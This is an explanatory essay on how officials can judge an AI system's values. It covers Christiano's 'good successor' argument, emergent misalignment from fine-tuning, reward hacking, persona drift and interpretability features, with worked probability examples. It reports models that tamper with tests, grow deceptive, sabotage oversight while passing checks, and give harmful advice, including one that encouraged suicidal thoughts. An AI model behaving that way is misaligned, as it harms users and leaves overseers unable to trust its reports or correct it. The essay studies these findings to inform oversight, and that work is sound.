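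In 2018, Christiano considered whether handing the future to an unaligned AI could ever be acceptable. He warned against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI whose choices people should welcome. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still make terrible use of the universe. He expected that developers would soon be able to make AIs that seem sympathetic, which would worsen the confusion.

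He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9. Suppose an unaligned AI will either do as well as an aligned one or produce nothing of value. People would then have to be more than 90% confident in its values before handing over control, so a default of 50%, or even 80%, would not be enough.

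Christiano's clearest example of a possible good successor was deliberately far-fetched. People would simulate evolution on an imitation Earth until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. They would come from nearly the same process as humans did, and Christiano doubted that a difference such as the simulated planets being 10% smaller than real ones would matter morally. People could also test whether the civilisation would do the same for others, and hand over control only if it would. Christiano admitted that this was a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI. The example bases trust on a similar origin, and a language model's origin is much less similar to ours.

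One commenter thought any AI good enough to be a successor would be aligned by definition. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if it was trying to please them. An AI could also share most human values without taking orders from anyone.

Christiano guessed that good but unaligned successors could recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He said more thought might move this estimate to 0% or above 90%. He would still strongly prefer an aligned AI, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

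### When a little training changes a model's character

A default is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. An official might expect an AI system to have human-like values because it learned from human writing, and trust it more because it has behaved well in tests. If the developer then retrains the system, both reasons may be out of date.

One example is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that had security flaws. The training taught the model to write flawed code and also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

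Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that broad misalignment can arise without training on flawed code. They wrote sets of wrong answers on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. Every set produced broad misalignment, while sets of correct answers did not. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones, and they are harder to find by skimming the data.

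Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, compared with less than 1% after training on sound advice. At a rate of 17%, three answers in a row would all seem fine 57% of the time (0.83³ ≈ 0.57). Some questions reveal misalignment much more readily than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could partly predict a model's scores on different questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

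These tests have weaknesses. Vetter and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and they note that critics consider the standard questions unrealistic and the results sensitive to the chosen cut-offs. But in a separate study with the same kind of judge, human annotators agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time.

A model's behaviour can remain human in some sense after emergent misalignment, because its answers sound like those of a villain in a story written by people. After this kind of retraining, the officials could still be right to assume that the purchasing system will act in recognisably human ways, but they would be wrong to assume that it will act decently. They need to know which of these they have been assuming.

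A model's earlier training can also affect how far a later change spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment with two rounds of fine-tuning. When the first round used no special instruction at the start of the conversation and the second round used a particular one, the second round's effects could spread more widely to conversations without that instruction. The ministry should therefore ask for the system's whole training history, not just the purpose of the latest update.

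For the officials, the warning sign is any retraining since the last broad test, even on something as dull as invoice codes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had put the chance of dissimilar values at 10%. They now think there is a 20% chance that an update changed the system's general character, and that if it did, the chance of dissimilar values is 70%. The new figure is

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.22.$$

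A precaution costing 15 would not have been worth taking before the update but is now. The officials could also repeat the broad tests, including questions unrelated to purchasing. If the update did cause emergent misalignment, it may be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had learned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and almost all the misalignment disappeared. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to correct.

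### More reinforcement learning and less human writing

The case for expecting human-like values depends largely on pretraining. It weakens as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training, especially if the scoring rewards something its designers didn't intend. Getting a high score without doing the task properly is called reward hacking, as when a model tampers with a program's tests so that the program passes.

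Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive, made things up more often and were more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee them. They still scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, so an official who looked only at that test would have noticed none of this. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a broader effect. Vetter and colleagues summarise the research as showing that emergent misalignment can arise from reinforcement learning with badly specified rewards, and even with rewards that seem harmless.

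The OpenAI team also produced broad misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding bad advice or insecure code. Each reward was a single number, which contains much less information than a set of sample answers, so the team suspects that the training drew on something the model had already learned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy". The misalignment was stronger in a version without safety training.

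These experiments changed what the scoring rewarded, not how much of the training was reinforcement learning. They don't show that a larger share of reinforcement learning is always worse, since rewarding good advice did not cause the same problem. A growing share is a reason to examine the scoring more closely and to rely less on the model having started with human text. The clearest warning signs would be cheating on tasks or a change in the character of the model's written reasoning.

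Replacing human writing with text written by other models also weakens the case. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. They made two sets of question-and-answer pairs from these pages. One kept the human author's content and tone, and the other used each page only as the starting point for a new exchange written by GPT-4o mini.

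Training on the human-written version never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and it often made models incoherent. The machine-written version produced up to about 11%, usually with far less incoherence. The subject matter also contributed. In Google's Gemma 3, machine-written exchanges based on villainous pages led to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for those based on random pages.

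Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the wording or the neater question-and-answer format made the difference. The secure code that repaired GPT-4o was also machine-made, so we can't conclude that human data are safe and machine-made data are dangerous. Machine-made examples seem to change a model's character efficiently in either direction. If the purchasing system's developer has switched to them, the officials should ask which model wrote them and whether and how anyone checked them.

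### Unfamiliar conversations and new powers

A model can also change its behaviour without retraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, so the researchers could use that resemblance to measure how far a model had drifted from its usual character.

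The models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and other well-defined tasks, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by keeping the internal measure within its normal range, without making the models less capable. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

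The ministry has mostly tested its system on invoices, a kind of task that keeps a model in character. It has much less evidence of how the system behaves in a long exchange with a supplier who is facing bankruptcy and begs for help. When the system starts to handle such conversations, officials should treat its record on invoices as only weak evidence of how it will behave in them.

New powers are harder to test in advance. If the system has only recommended orders, nobody has seen what it does when it can sign them. Its values may be the same, but it can now take some actions that would have been pointless before. A change in its permissions is therefore the sign to watch for. The ministry could raise the system's spending limit in stages, restoring the full check at each stage until it has a record of how the system uses its new authority.

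### What looking inside can replace

Mechanistic information could eventually make the default much less important. Suppose the ministry could learn for certain whether the system's values are dissimilar before deciding on the precaution that costs 40. An official who puts the chance of dissimilar values at 50% would then pay for the precaution only half the time, which cuts the expected cost from 40 to 20 and makes the information worth up to 20. For an official who puts the chance at 99.9%, the information is worth only 0.04, because that official would almost certainly buy the precaution anyway. An official with an extreme default therefore has little reason to look for the evidence that could correct it.

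No method gives a certain answer, but researchers have found features inside models that affect how the models behave. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

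They compared GPT-4o before and after it learned from bad examples, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

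The feature sometimes revealed a problem before the behavioural tests did. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the models scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was already noticeably more active. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model had passed the main test. The officials would have good reason to give such a finding more weight than a clean test record.

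Vetter and colleagues found similar features in smaller models. Strengthening one of them in a normal version of Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had produced. In a misaligned version of Gemma 2, strengthening a feature linked to polite uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. But only about a fifth of the features they had picked as promising caused misalignment when strengthened, so a plausible label doesn't prove that a feature matters.

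It is much harder to say how much of a model's values these methods reveal. Lu and colleagues found differences among characters that account for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal activity during ordinary conversations. Those percentages don't measure how much of the models' values the researchers found. Much of the remaining variation probably concerns the subject and grammar of the reply, and identifying the character a model is playing doesn't necessarily reveal its final goals.

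Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the features they find. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified 171 representations of emotions, such as curiosity and desperation, inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that they influence its output. They called these functional emotions, without claiming that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies that an animal's emotions also reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation. If so, finding a representation of desperation inside the purchasing system would help predict what it writes, but would not establish that it is desperate to achieve anything.

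Descriptions of features can also mislead in the other direction. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) notes that a model can write fluent, balanced ethical prose while its most prominent features seem to concern the subject matter rather than ethics. To say what produced the model's verdict, researchers would have to change those features and see whether the verdict changed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, cannot yet replace broad behavioural testing.

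Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than the ministry would. They already knew what the bad behaviour looked like, could produce it easily, and could compare the same model before and after brief training. The ministry wants to know about problems that nobody has described yet, in a system whose original version it may never have seen.

An example with invented numbers shows what a reassuring result could do for the officials. Suppose they begin with a 50% chance that the system has decent values, a 25% chance that it has taken on a villainous character, and a 25% chance that it has some unfamiliar goal, such as calculating digits of pi. They inspect the toxic persona feature and find it inactive. They would expect this 95% of the time if the system's values are decent, 10% of the time if it is villainous, and 95% of the time if its goal is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities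 become:

| | Before the inspection | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Decent values | 50% | 64% |
| Villainous character | 25% | 3% |
| Unfamiliar goal | 25% | 32% |

The inspection has nearly ruled out the villain and made the unfamiliar goal more likely. The total chance of dissimilar values has fallen from 50% to about 36%, so the full check is no longer worth its cost of 40, though the partial check, which costs 10, still is. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the unfamiliar goal, for which the officials are still relying on their default.
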